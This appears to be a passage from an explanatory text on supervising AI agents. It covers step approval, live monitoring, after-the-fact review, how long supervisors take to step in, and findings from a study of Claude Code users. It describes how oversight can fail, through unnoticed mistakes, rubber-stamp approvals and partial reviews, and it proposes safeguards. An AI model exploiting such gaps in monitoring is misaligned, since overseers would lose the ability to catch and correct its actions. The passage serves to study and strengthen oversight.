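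### Supervising AI agents

An AI agent is a program that works through a task in many steps, such as editing software, running it and correcting the errors. A person may approve each step, watch the agent and interrupt it, or review the work afterwards. The NRC's procedure can be applied to all three arrangements, but the time available may be much shorter than it appears, because an agent can make a mistake without raising any alarm and then continue working.

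Suppose an agent takes an action every five seconds and its supervisor reads the log every ten minutes. A mistake will go unseen for five minutes on average, during which the agent takes another 60 actions. If one of those permanently deletes a customer's records, the supervisor may read the log carefully and still be too late. (These figures are invented.)

Manheim and Homewood separate control, which acts before or during operation to prevent failures, from oversight, which includes management's role and reviews after the event. Live monitoring is a form of oversight that can prevent harm only if the supervisor can understand the problem and trigger a control before the harm occurs. They argue that a person cannot meaningfully oversee an AI's changes to complex software in real time, because even the software's developers often do not understand what a change will do. Automatic tests or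 mathematical proofs can catch some errors instead.

Requiring approval before each action gives the supervisor as much time as they want, but the time helps only if they use it. Manheim and Homewood warn that some systems include a person only as a formality. If the supervisor has to approve hundreds of harmless steps, a harmful one may get no more attention than the rest.

In February 2026, the AI company Anthropic published a study of how people supervise its coding agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent proceed without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy*, a summary of the study, reports that this share was above 40% among people who had used the agent at least 750 times. It also reports that the interruption rate rose from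 5% among people with about ten sessions to about 9% among experienced users.

Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes the same shift from approving each action to stepping in when something looks unusual. These users had moved from "in the loop" to "on the loop", in the terms used for weapons. Experienced users might have interrupted more because they had learned to spot mistakes, but they may also have given the agent harder work, in which it made more mistakes. Some may have interrupted because they changed their minds.

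The summary's median of 45 seconds for a turn measures how long the agent worked, not how quickly a person responded, and none of the other figures is a takeover time either. The figures also do not show how long a mistake had gone on before someone interrupted, or how many mistakes nobody caught. It is unclear whether anyone has measured takeover time for people supervising AI agents.

Researchers could measure takeover time by planting mistakes in an agent's work without warning the supervisor. They would record the time from the mistake to the interruption and how many irreversible actions the agent took in between. They should also measure how long the supervisor needs to resume the work safely. Pressing "stop" may take a second, but the supervisor then has to find out what the agent changed and which changes to keep.

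If people respond too slowly, the designer can use the remedies from the worked example. The agent could work on a copy of the files, hold outgoing emails for several minutes or wait for approval before deleting anything. Software could also block some actions outright. These measures give the supervisor more time without slowing every harmless step.

Reviewing actions afterwards is enough when people can find mistakes and reverse them easily, as a bank sometimes can with a fraudulent payment. Manheim and Homewood suggest measuring how well a review works by multiplying the share of cases it covers, the share of failures it detects and the share of those it remedies. If reviewers check half of an agent's actions, notice 80% of the mistakes in them and reverse 90% of those, they correct only 36% of all mistakes. Even thorough reviewers can't correct irreversible mistakes, so the designer needs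 to prevent them.
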